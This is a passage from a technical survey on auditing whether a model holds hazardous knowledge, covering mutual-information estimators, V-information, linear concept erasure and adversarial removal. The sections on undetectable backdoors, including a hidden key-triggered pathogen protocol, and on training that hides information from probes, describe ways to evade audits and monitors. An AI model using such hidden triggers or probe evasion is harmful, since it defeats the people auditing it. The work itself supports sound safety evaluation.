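The true pair also appears in the denominator, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the estimate can't exceed $\ln K$. For a batch of 64, that limit is 4.16 nats, even if the variables share 100 nats of information. The limit hardly matters for a yes/no label. If the activation fully determines a balanced label, the true mutual information is 0.693 nats, and a perfect critic with batches of 64 gives about 0.685. An InfoNCE estimate far below the true value in such an audit is therefore almost certainly due to an imperfect critic.

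### Bias, overfitting and variance

A critic may be weak because its network is too small or it was trained on too little data. Either way, the estimate is too low on average, and more test pairs don't correct it.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) show how large this bias can be in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. They generated pairs of variables that share 4 bits, spread over 10, 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, and passed each variable through a random network with 500 outputs. With 10 hidden dimensions, InfoNCE recovered the 4 bits from a few hundred samples. With 100, critics with fewer than 100 internal dimensions failed, and larger ones found only part of the information from about 100,000 samples. With 500, each dimension carries only about 0.008 bits, and the estimate stayed far below 4 bits for every critic and sample size they tried. They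 also describe a threshold sample size that rises steeply with the number of hidden dimensions. Below it, the estimate is close to zero whatever the critic, so an auditor with too few samples would miss almost all of the 4 bits.

Overfitting instead pushes estimates up, as it does for a probe. A critic that has memorised the labels of 256 activations can produce an estimate near 0.69 nats on those same activations when the true information is zero. Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked estimates on both training and held-out data for the 4-bit task, with 256 pairs and with 16,384. The training estimates rose past the true value with no visible sign of having done so, though InfoNCE eventually reached its ceiling. The held-out estimates rose for a while and then collapsed.

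To correct this, they find the point in training where the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate from that point. In their experiments the result never overshot the truth significantly, but an estimate computed on training data no longer has a guarantee. They also repeat the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and report failure if the results don't follow a straight line. This check catches many bad estimates, but they warn that a critic from too restricted a class can still produce a straight line and a wrong answer.

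They are not very concerned about modest underestimation, because it shrinks with more data. They consider overestimation the error to avoid, because it leads scientists to report relationships that don't exist. An auditor who wants to certify that a model lacks certain knowledge has more reason to avoid underestimation.

Variance is the scatter between one sample and the next. It matters most for estimators that average $e^T$ over shuffled pairs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, studied MINE and a related lower bound called NWJ, after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

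$$I_{\text{NWJ}} = \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T-1}\big].$$

Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from $n$ shuffled pairs is provably at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$. For 10 nats and a batch of 64, this means a standard deviation of at least 18.5 nats, so an estimate from a single batch is useless. For a perfectly revealed yes/no label, the minimum is 0.125 nats with 64 pairs and 0.01 with 10,000. Variance is therefore manageable in most audits, but a weak critic is a much harder problem.

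Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping the critic's scores to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ in the second term of MINE's formula, but not in the first. They call the result SMILE, for "smoothed mutual information 'lower-bound' estimator" (the inner quotation marks are theirs). Suppose the variables are independent, $\tau$ is 5, and a bad critic gives every pair a score of 10. The first term is 10 and the second is 5, so the estimate is 5 nats when the true value is zero. Training normally prevents a critic this bad, but Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE greatly overestimated a true value of 8 bits once the dataset was large.

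### Estimates that bound neither side

McAllester and Stratos recommend an estimator without a critic. They train one model to predict $Y$ alone and another to predict $Y$ from $Z$, and subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on anything. With $q(y)$ for the first model and $q(y\mid z)$ for the second,

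$$\hat I - I = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,q(y\mid z)\big)\big],$$

apart from sampling error. A poor model of $Y$ alone pushes the estimate up, and a poor model of $Y$ given $Z$ pushes it down. If the auditor already knows the entropy of $Y$, as with a balanced label, the first error vanishes and what remains is the probe's lower bound.

The difference of entropies measures large amounts of information well. McAllester and Stratos tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, training every estimator for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. When the true value was 106.3 nats, the difference of entropies gave 104.2, MINE gave 34.6 and InfoNCE gave 4.85, its ceiling. They had tuned every estimator's settings to get as close as possible to the known true value, which an auditor can't do. On real text, they shuffled pairs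 of news articles and pairs of translated sentences so that the true information should be about zero, and got −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of that size are small compared with the 120 bits they measured for related articles, but they would hide a one-bit label.

Diffusion estimators such as MINDE train a network to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other. The estimate adds up the squared differences between the two sets of predictions. A network that ignores the second variable predicts the same thing both times and gives exactly zero. A network trained on too little data makes random errors, and since squares are never negative, those errors can be counted as information. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that these estimators tend to overestimate when samples are few.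 One variant, MINDE-J, was off by 4.06 nats on pairs of image features that shared no information.

### CLUB with a learned substitute

For an upper bound, many researchers turn to CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, define it as

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}[\ln p(y\mid z)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ln p(y\mid z)].$$

The first term is the average log-probability of a label given its own activation, and the second is the average given an unrelated activation. If $p(y\mid z)$ is the true conditional distribution, the result is never below the mutual information. The gap is the average over $y$ of $\ln p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ln p(y\mid z)]$, which can't be negative because $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y\mid z)$ over activations, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

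An auditor doesn't know $p(y\mid z)$, and anyone who did could calculate the information directly for a simple label. In practice a trained network $q(y\mid z)$ takes its place. Suppose this network ignores the activation and always predicts the same distribution $r(y)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}[\ln r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ln r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}[\ln r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}[\ln r(y)] = 0.$$

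The supposed upper bound is exactly zero, however much information the activations carry. A linear network would converge to this on the label that depends on whether two units differ, and any practical network would converge to it on an encrypted label.

With a partly trained network, CLUB can give almost any estimate. If the activation completely determines a balanced yes/no label, and the network always gives probability $c$ to the correct answer, CLUB equals $\tfrac12\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The true mutual information is 0.69 nats, but CLUB gives 0.20 for $c = 0.6$, 0.69 for $c = 0.8$, and 2.30 for $c = 0.99$. With the true conditional distribution, $c$ is 1 and CLUB is infinite, which is a valid upper bound but a useless one.

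Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the learned version "no longer guarantees" an upper bound. They say it remains one if the joint distribution implied by $q$ is at least as close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true joint distribution as to the distribution of shuffled pairs. A network that ignores its input fails this condition by exactly $I(Y;Z)$. They add that when the condition fails, the error is smaller than any bound $\varepsilon$ on the divergence between the true conditional distribution and $q$. But that divergence is the network's loss minus $H(Y\mid Z)$, so proving it small requires a lower bound on $H(Y\mid Z)$, which the auditor lacked to begin with.

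In the CLUB paper's simulations, the learned version did stay above the true value. The tests used 20-dimensional Gaussian variables sharing 2 to 10 nats, with 4,000 batches of 64 pairs at each level, and were repeated with one variable linearly mixed and cubed. But those relationships are easy for a small network to learn. CLUB is mainly meant to be minimised during training, and it can be useful for that without being a valid bound. An appendix to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) nevertheless sets out to prove that CLUB is an upper bound "for any variational distribution", but it derives the inequality for the true conditional distribution and then substitutes the learned one.

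### The information-bottleneck bound

There is a variational upper bound that a poor fit cannot invalidate. It comes from work on the information bottleneck, a way of training a representation $Z$ to keep what a task needs from the input $X$ and as little else as possible. The network must add random noise of a known kind, so that the distribution $p(z\mid x)$ is available as a formula. For any reference distribution $r(z)$,

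$$I(X;Z) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side exceeds the true value by $\mathrm{KL}(p(z)\,\|\,r(z))$, where $p(z)$ is the overall distribution of the representation. A bad choice of $r$ can therefore only make the bound too high.

Suppose the input is a fair coin toss, and the network outputs +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The true information is about 0.337 nats. A Gaussian reference with mean 0 and variance 2 gives an upper bound of 0.347 nats, one with mean 0 and variance 1 gives 0.5, and a badly misplaced one with mean 3 and variance 1 gives 5. All three bounds are valid. The two-worlds argument doesn't apply here because the auditor knows how the network produces $Z$ from $X$ and doesn't have to infer it from samples. Only the average over inputs needs a margin of error.

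However, the bound covers all the information the representation carries about its input, including useful content. If a label depends only on the input, the representation can't hold more information about the label than about the input, so the bound also applies to hazardous labels. But using it to certify less than 0.08 bits about virology would require a representation that carries less than 0.08 bits about the whole prompt. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a network trained with this bound misclassified 1.13% of images. By Fano's inequality, its representation must hold at least 3.2 bits about which of the ten digits an image shows, so no valid upper bound on its total information can be below 3.2 bits.

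The bound is uninformative for an ordinary network, which adds no noise. In the coin example, reducing the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and using a Gaussian reference with matching mean and variance raises the bound to 4.6 nats, although a coin toss contains at most 0.69 nats of information. As the noise goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity because $p(z\mid x)$ shrinks to a single point.

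A better reference could fix the coin example, but in a real deterministic network the true information is no more helpful than the bound. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) covers networks with several common activation functions. If the input varies continuously, the information between it and any layer is infinite. If the input is discrete, the information is the same constant for almost all settings of the weights. For a language model, that constant would be the full entropy of the prompt, which agrees with Pimentel and colleagues' result on untrained networks. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) concludes that in the infinite case, a finite estimate depends more on the estimator and the dataset than on the true information.

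An auditor could add known noise to the activations and bound how much information remains. That bound would apply only to the noisy activations, and anyone who has downloaded the model can compute the clean ones.

### Tests on data with known answers

The early tests used Gaussian variables because their correlation determines their mutual information exactly. Poole and colleagues used 20-dimensional pairs and batches of 64, and raised the correlation in stages. InfoNCE's estimates levelled off at its ceiling, while NWJ's varied widely. Each training step used fresh data, so the estimators could not overfit. Poole and colleagues list this as a limitation.

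Song and Ermon repeated these tasks and added consistency checks on images, where nobody knows the true value. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when an image is processed further, and should be twice as large for two independent pairs of images as for one. No estimator passed every check. When the information was large, the critic-based estimators gave about the same value for two pairs as for one, so they missed about half of the information.

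Abdelaleem and colleagues tested their procedure on a standard suite of 40 datasets with up to 50 dimensions, using 9,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Plain InfoNCE underestimated the true value in all the examples they highlight. It gave 1.40 nats for 50-dimensional Gaussians, where the true value was 1.62, and 0.70 nats for 25-dimensional Gaussians twisted into spirals, where the true value was 1.02. Their procedure gave 1.60 ± 0.03 and 0.97 ± 0.24 nats on the same two datasets. On noisy pairs of handwritten digits that have only the digit's identity in common, their procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, against a true value of about 3.3.

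They also tried photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With features from a fixed, previously trained network, the estimate settled at about 4 bits, which they call an "empirical upper bound" on what an estimator could achieve. The fixed features may have discarded some of the information in the photographs, so this figure is not an upper bound on that information.

Foresti and colleagues built a broader benchmark and found no estimator that was best everywhere. In one test, they used 50,000 pairs of raw 784-pixel digit images and controlled how much information the images in each pair shared about the digit. When the true value was zero, MINE and NWJ were both correct to two decimals. At 0.5 nats, MINE was off by 0.24 and NWJ by 0.41. If NWJ's error was downward, as expected of a lower bound, it missed about four fifths of the information. An auditor who checked either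 estimator on shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, would have found no sign of these errors.

The same estimators were nearly perfect on features that a trained network had extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs, with errors of at most 0.03 nats for 16 features per photograph and at most 0.05 for 512. They failed on the raw photographs. Compressing the data cannot add information, so the improvement came entirely from making the information easier to find.

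The benchmark also includes two estimators that use the distances between neighbouring samples and train no network. On the 16 features, one of them, KSG, was accurate to within 0.01 nats. The other, WKL, had errors equal to the true values when those were 0.50, 1.00, 1.50, 2.00 and 2.30 nats, as would happen if it always returned zero.

An estimate that barely changes when an auditor enlarges the network and the sample can still be wrong by more than a nat. On one-dimensional test data, InfoNCE with a network 64 units wide had an average error of 1.20 nats with 1,000 samples and 1.07 with 10,000. At 10,000 samples, widening the network from 16 units to 128 only reduced the error from 1.14 to 1.07. Much of this error probably comes from datasets with high information, since Foresti and colleagues find that critic-based estimators stay accurate with as few as 500 samples when the information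 is low.

| Estimator | Direction of the bound | Effect of a weak network |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | Lower bound in theory, neither when computed from a finite sample | Too low |
| NWJ | Lower bound on average, on fresh data | Too low |
| InfoNCE | Lower bound on average, on fresh data; at most $\ln K$ | Too low |
| SMILE | Neither | Too low or too high |
| Difference of entropies | Neither | Too low if the model that sees $Z$ is poor, too high if the other one is |
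| Diffusion (MINDE) | Neither | Zero if it ignores the second variable, often too high if it had few samples |
| CLUB, true conditional distribution | Upper bound | No network needed |
| CLUB, learned substitute | Neither | Zero if the substitute ignores its input |
| Information-bottleneck bound | Upper bound, if the network's noise is known | Too high if the reference fits poorly |

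## Guarantees that hold for one class of readers

No realistic sample can rule out that some untried predictor can predict the label from a high-dimensional activation. An auditor can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to predictors in a stated class. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined V-information, a quantity for such claims, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, and proved that samples can bound it from both above and below.

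### Definition and sample guarantee

A predictor $q$ in the class $\mathcal V$ assigns a probability to each label, either after seeing the activation $Z$ or without seeing it. V-information is the drop in the best achievable expected loss when the predictors may see the activation:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\ln q(Y)]-\inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\ln q(Y\mid Z)].$$

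The predictors must be free to ignore the activation, so that V-information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller but can still make any constant prediction, V-information is at most the mutual information and may be far less, so an upper bound on V-information is not an upper bound on mutual information.

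To estimate V-information, an auditor replaces the expectations with averages over $N$ samples and finds the member of the class that fits those samples best. If the logarithms of the predicted probabilities stay between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\big|\le 4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit noise on $N$ samples. For simple classes it typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

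Xu and colleagues work out the guarantee for linear predictors of a numerical target. If activations, targets and weights all have length at most 1, their formula gives a margin of 0.05 nats at 95% confidence from about 480,000 samples, however many numbers each activation contains. If activations can have length up to 10, the same margin takes about 210 million samples.

The guarantee is possible because a small class leaves the auditor fewer readers to rule out. The average loss on the sample is then close to the true loss for every reader in the class at once, so if no reader does well on the sample, none does much better on the whole distribution.

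### Training loss errs on the safe side

A simpler argument works if the auditor needs only an upper bound. The auditor picks the predictor that fits the sample best, so its training loss is on average no higher than the best true loss in the class. Label entropy minus training loss therefore tends to overestimate the information that the class can extract. This is the safe direction for a certificate, so the auditor only has to add a margin for sampling error. Held-out loss, the usual choice for probes, makes the estimate too low on average.

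Suppose an auditor tests for a balanced yes/no label using logistic regression, with weights capped so that the predicted probabilities stay between 1% and 99%. With 100,000 passages, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.026 bits. If a layer of 4,096 numbers carried no information about the label, overfitting would still lower the training loss by roughly 0.03 bits. The auditor could then certify that logistic regressions with this cap extract less than about 0.06 bits from the layer, on passages drawn from the same collection.

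The argument holds for any class, but a class that can memorise 100,000 labels reaches almost zero training loss. The upper bound is then 1 bit, which the auditor already knew. This agrees with the two-worlds argument, since a class that contains the random table can also fit coin tosses.

The auditor must also find the best predictor. For logistic regression the loss is convex, so standard software can get arbitrarily close to the minimum. Training a deep network has no such guarantee. If training stops at a mediocre network, the training loss is too high and the supposed upper bound may be too low. For example, a network with one small hidden layer can recover the full bit from the earlier label that depends on 20 particular units out of 4,096, but training would first have to find those 20.

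Researchers who estimate V-information with language models acknowledge the problem. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) propose tests for datasets, and a dataset passes some of them if the estimate is below 0.01 bits. They note that it may not be possible to find the best member of a neural class, and that the estimate can be too high or too low. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) assume that the trained model is the best one. Such estimates may be good enough for studying datasets or product listings, the purposes of these papers, but a certificate would need proof.

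### A label that linear readers cannot use

The earlier example of two independent random units, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, shows how much the choice of class matters. The label $Y = Z_1 \oplus Z_2$ ("xor") is 1 when the units differ. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of information that exists only in a combination, because either unit alone carries 0 bits about $Y$.

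A logistic regression takes both units as input, computes a score $b+w_1z_1+w_2z_2$ and converts it to a probability. Whatever the weights, the average score is $b+(w_1+w_2)/2$ both when the units match and when they differ. Because the loss is convex, spreading the scores around this shared average cannot reduce the expected loss. The loss is therefore lowest when $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are all zero and the regression assigns 50% to each label. That loss is 1 bit, so the V-information is zero.

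A network with two hidden units gets the whole bit. It computes $h_1=\max(0,z_1+z_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,z_1+z_2-1)$, and $h_1-2h_2$ equals $Y$ in all four cases.

A linear rule can beat chance even when linear readers have zero bits of V-information. The rule "answer 1 unless both units are 0" only needs a threshold on $z_1+z_2$, and it is right in three cases out of four. If the mutual information were zero, Fano's inequality would limit every reader to 50% accuracy. V-information is measured in log loss, which scores probabilities, so a reader who gives only yes-or-no answers can be right more often than a value of zero suggests. An auditor therefore can't use Fano's inequality to turn a bound on V-information into a limit on accuracy.

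### Computation can create usable information

Suppose we give the linear reader the product $z_1z_2$ as a third input. Since $Y = z_1+z_2-2z_1z_2$, the reader can now recover the full bit. This one multiplication raises the V-information from zero to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. By the data processing inequality, processing the inputs cannot raise their mutual information with $Y$.

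V-information can increase with processing, which is sometimes useful. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline, such as the word itself, and another on the baseline plus a layer's activations. The difference between the two results measures what the network's computation has made easier to read. Mutual information can't show this when the prompt already determines the label.

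The bound has a weakness as a certificate because it covers only readers of the unprocessed activations. An attacker who processes the activations first is using a more powerful reader, which falls outside the certified class. Fine-tuning takes the attacker further outside that class because it changes the layers that produce the activations.

Even the ordinary output layer of a language model can fall outside the class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with opposite quadrants sharing a label. As in the xor example, a linear reader gets no information about the label. But a classifier that chooses among four options can learn to predict the quadrant, which determines the label, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that its answers can carry almost the full bit. Under their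 assumptions, a classifier with only two options cannot leak the label in this way, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments.

### What linear erasure proves

The cleanest certificate for a class of readers comes from least-squares concept erasure, a method for editing activations that Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that no linear reader can beat the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is the same as for xor. By convexity, a linear reader's loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by the average for its label. If those averages are equal, that replacement makes the reader's prediction constant.

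LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(z)=z-W^{+}PW\big(z-\mathbb E[Z]\big).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, this removes a single direction. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

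The V-information is therefore exactly zero for linear readers. The proof doesn't involve searching for a probe, so a weak probe can't invalidate the result. But the proof applies to the distribution whose averages LEACE made equal, which in practice is the sample used to fit LEACE.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much difference this makes. They applied LEACE to representations of face photographs from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes. Their score is the chance that a reader ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time, which is mathematically guaranteed. They point out that this result does not measure leakage on new data. On new data, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, and small neural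 networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a linear attacker who knows one extra fact. He and colleagues took representations of chest X-rays and erased whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. In one analysis they fitted LEACE on the data to be released, so the guarantee held exactly. A logistic regression that was also given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 at predicting the tube within the two diagnosis groups. They prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the erased attribute is associated with something the representation must keep linearly readable. Hazardous virology and ordinary biology are probably associated in this way.

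There is some evidence that linear readers capture most of the information a network uses. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) concludes from similar erasures that most of the syntactic information used in translation and semantic parsing is linear. The paper also checks that linear probes find nothing after erasure, but this adds little because LEACE guarantees that result on the fitting data. However, an attacker can also read information that the network doesn't use.

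Newer methods aim to stop nonlinear readers, but researchers test these methods by attacking them, so the results are again lower bounds. *MANCE* (2026) compares several methods by the leakage measured on held-out data. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) adds three kinds of attacker because one kind of probe may miss what another detects. On biographies, these attackers recovered gender with an accuracy 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common answer. On another dataset, one attacker exceeded that baseline by about 7 points. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

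### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

Even if the class included every test that runs in a reasonable time, and the auditor had the weights, passing all of these tests would not establish that a network has no hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for backdoors, which are planted mechanisms that let someone with a secret key control the output by slightly changing the input.

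Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. The altered network checks whether its input contains a valid signature and, if it does, changes its answer. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, even with access to the weights. An auditor with the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

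In their second construction, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data. An efficient test that passes honest networks 95% of the time must therefore pass backdoored ones at almost the same rate. The proof covers two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random. It also assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in lattices, a problem whose difficulty some modern encryption relies on.

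Fine-tuning may leave a backdoor intact. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent does not change it, whatever the loss function. They apply this method to the signature construction and leave open how far it extends to the second construction.

These backdoors only flip a classifier's decision, but a dishonest developer could adapt the idea to hide a protocol for making a pathogen. The developer would store the text in encrypted form and have the network decrypt it only when the prompt contains the key. No feasible amount of questioning without the key would bring the text out. So a certificate based on questioning has to assume that nobody planted such a mechanism, or must come with evidence about how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that training ran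 as specified, with random numbers the developer did not choose.

Someone has to plant the backdoor deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training or unlearning hides knowledge in this way. It also doesn't prove that a backdoor in a large language model can be hidden from an auditor who reads the weights. Someone who downloads the model without the key gains nothing from the signature construction. The second construction is less secure, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key.

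Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the threat further by considering an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. To hide a trigger from such a defender, an attacker must therefore tamper with something other than labels, such as the weights or the random numbers. But the defender reconstructs the trigger from examples, and an auditor who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no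 examples to start from.

### Are the attackers in the class?

A guarantee can be useful even if it holds only for one class of readers. Xu and colleagues recall that Shannon found perfect secrecy essentially impossible against an adversary with unlimited computing power, and that cryptographers responded by restricting the adversary. People rely on encryption although a large enough computer could break it. If every attacker who matters belongs to $\mathcal V$, a bound on V-information may be enough for safety. It may even be a better standard than low mutual information, which an ignorant model would normally fail along with an expert one.

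Choosing $\mathcal V$ is difficult. Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing it for reasons outside the theory, which for an auditor means deciding who the attackers are and what they can do. Cryptographers allow every algorithm that runs within a set limit on computation. That class includes attackers who process the data first, so an attacker who adds one multiplication is still in it. Linear readers are a far narrower class. The method fails for classes much broader than linear readers, because the training loss no longer gives a useful bound and nobody can be sure of finding the best predictor.

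Assuming a narrow class of readers can be realistic if the developer controls who reads the activations. For example, a company might run the model on its own servers and pass the activations only to a fixed linear classifier. He et al. recommend access restrictions or data use agreements where nonlinear attackers are a concern. A developer who releases the weights has no such control, and anyone who can train a network is a potential attacker.

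An auditor could still argue that extracting the knowledge would take more resources than an attacker has. Cryptographers support such claims by showing that breaking a system would also solve a problem that has resisted decades of attempts. No comparable argument is available for a network that has gone through unlearning, so the claim would rest on the attacks people have tried.

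## Models trained to defeat a probe

Failed attacks are even weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to make those same attacks fail. In adversarial removal, developers train a network on its ordinary task while training a probe to predict a chosen attribute from the network's activations. They also adjust the network to raise the probe's loss. By the end, the probe often does no better than guessing. Researchers have tested how much information a different probe can still recover, in text classifiers and more recently in language models.

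### An adversary at chance, an attacker above it

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders, networks that turn a tweet into a list of 300 numbers. Each encoding was meant to help predict either whether the tweet had contained positive or negative emojis or whether it had mentioned another user, while hiding the writer's race, gender or age. An algorithm assigned the race labels using location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data, so guessing is right 50% of the time for every attribute.

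During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict the attribute from the encoding. The adversary's weights moved to lower its own loss $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the encoder $h$ and the task classifier $c$ pursued

$$\min_{h,c}\; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard the encoder works against the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict the attribute. It had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same tweets. For race in the emoji task, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time after 50 passes through the data, and the attacker 56.0%.

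| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarially trained encoder | Attacker's lead over the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

The lead in the first row is 5 points rather than 7 because an adversary that is right 49% of the time is as informative as one right 51%. For gender, adversarial training removed less than two of the ten points by which the attacker beat chance.

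Each accuracy gives a lower bound on the same mutual information. For race in the mention task, the attacker's 63.1% accuracy gives a lower bound of 0.05 bits on what the encoding carries. The adversary's accuracy, within 4 points of chance, gives a bound of only about 0.004 bits. An auditor who relied on the adversary would have reported less than a tenth of the bound obtainable with an identical network.

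Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising and checked whether the encoder had removed the attributes only from the tweets it trained on. The attributes had leaked from those tweets too, since attackers trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest were right 58.1% to 64.3% of the time. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the attacker's accuracy for race in the emoji task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The gap probably arose because the adversary was trained against an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker was trained against a fixed one.

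### Larger adversaries, and more of them

Elazar and Goldberg widened the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, while keeping the attacker's at 300, and this helped in some cases. For gender, the attacker's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 55.4% with an 8,000-unit adversary. For age, it fell to 54.3% with 500 units but rose to 60.2% with 5,000. For race in the emoji task, no larger adversary did better than the original 300-unit one.

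Using several adversaries at once had similarly uneven effects. For race in the emoji task, the attacker reached 57.4% against an encoder trained with two adversaries and 54.8% with five. The encoder could not learn the emoji task with ten adversaries or with $\lambda$ raised to 5, and no setting stopped the leak completely.

The problem persists in newer networks. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used adversarial training to try to remove patients' sex from representations of chest X-rays. They tested eight adversary strengths, each with five random seeds. Newly trained probes still ranked a random male patient above a random female one about 95% of the time, compared with 98% without adversarial training.

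Elazar later joined Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues in repeating the gender and age experiments, and the results weaken part of the original finding (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, 2019). On tweets by authors absent from the training data, the attackers were right about 53.5% of the time. On other collections of tweets, blogs and hotel reviews, accuracy mostly fell to near 50%, although it reached 55.1% for age in blogs. The attackers had apparently learned correlations specific to one sample.

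Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, the attribute that had leaked most. They also applied the old attackers to the new texts instead of training new ones, so the low scores don't establish that the encodings of those texts hide the writer's gender or age. Their advice to test probes on data from other sources is sound, but a probe's failure on such data doesn't show that the information is absent.

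### Removing information or moving it

Training can raise a probe's loss by removing information, which leaves less for any method to recover, or by increasing the probe's own error, which leaves the information available to other methods. For a given rise in loss, the probe's lower bound on the information falls by the same amount in both cases.

Suppose one unit in a network stores a balanced yes/no label, and a linear probe reads it without error. Training could fix the unit at a constant value, which deletes the label and raises the probe's loss to 1 bit. It could also make the network flip the unit whenever a second, random unit is on. This also raises the best linear probe's loss to 1 bit, but the two units together still determine the label, as in the xor example, so a later layer can decode it. Since both changes raise the probe's loss equally, training against the probe does not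 favour deleting the label over hiding it. If the label helps with the main task, hiding it allows a lower task loss than deleting it.

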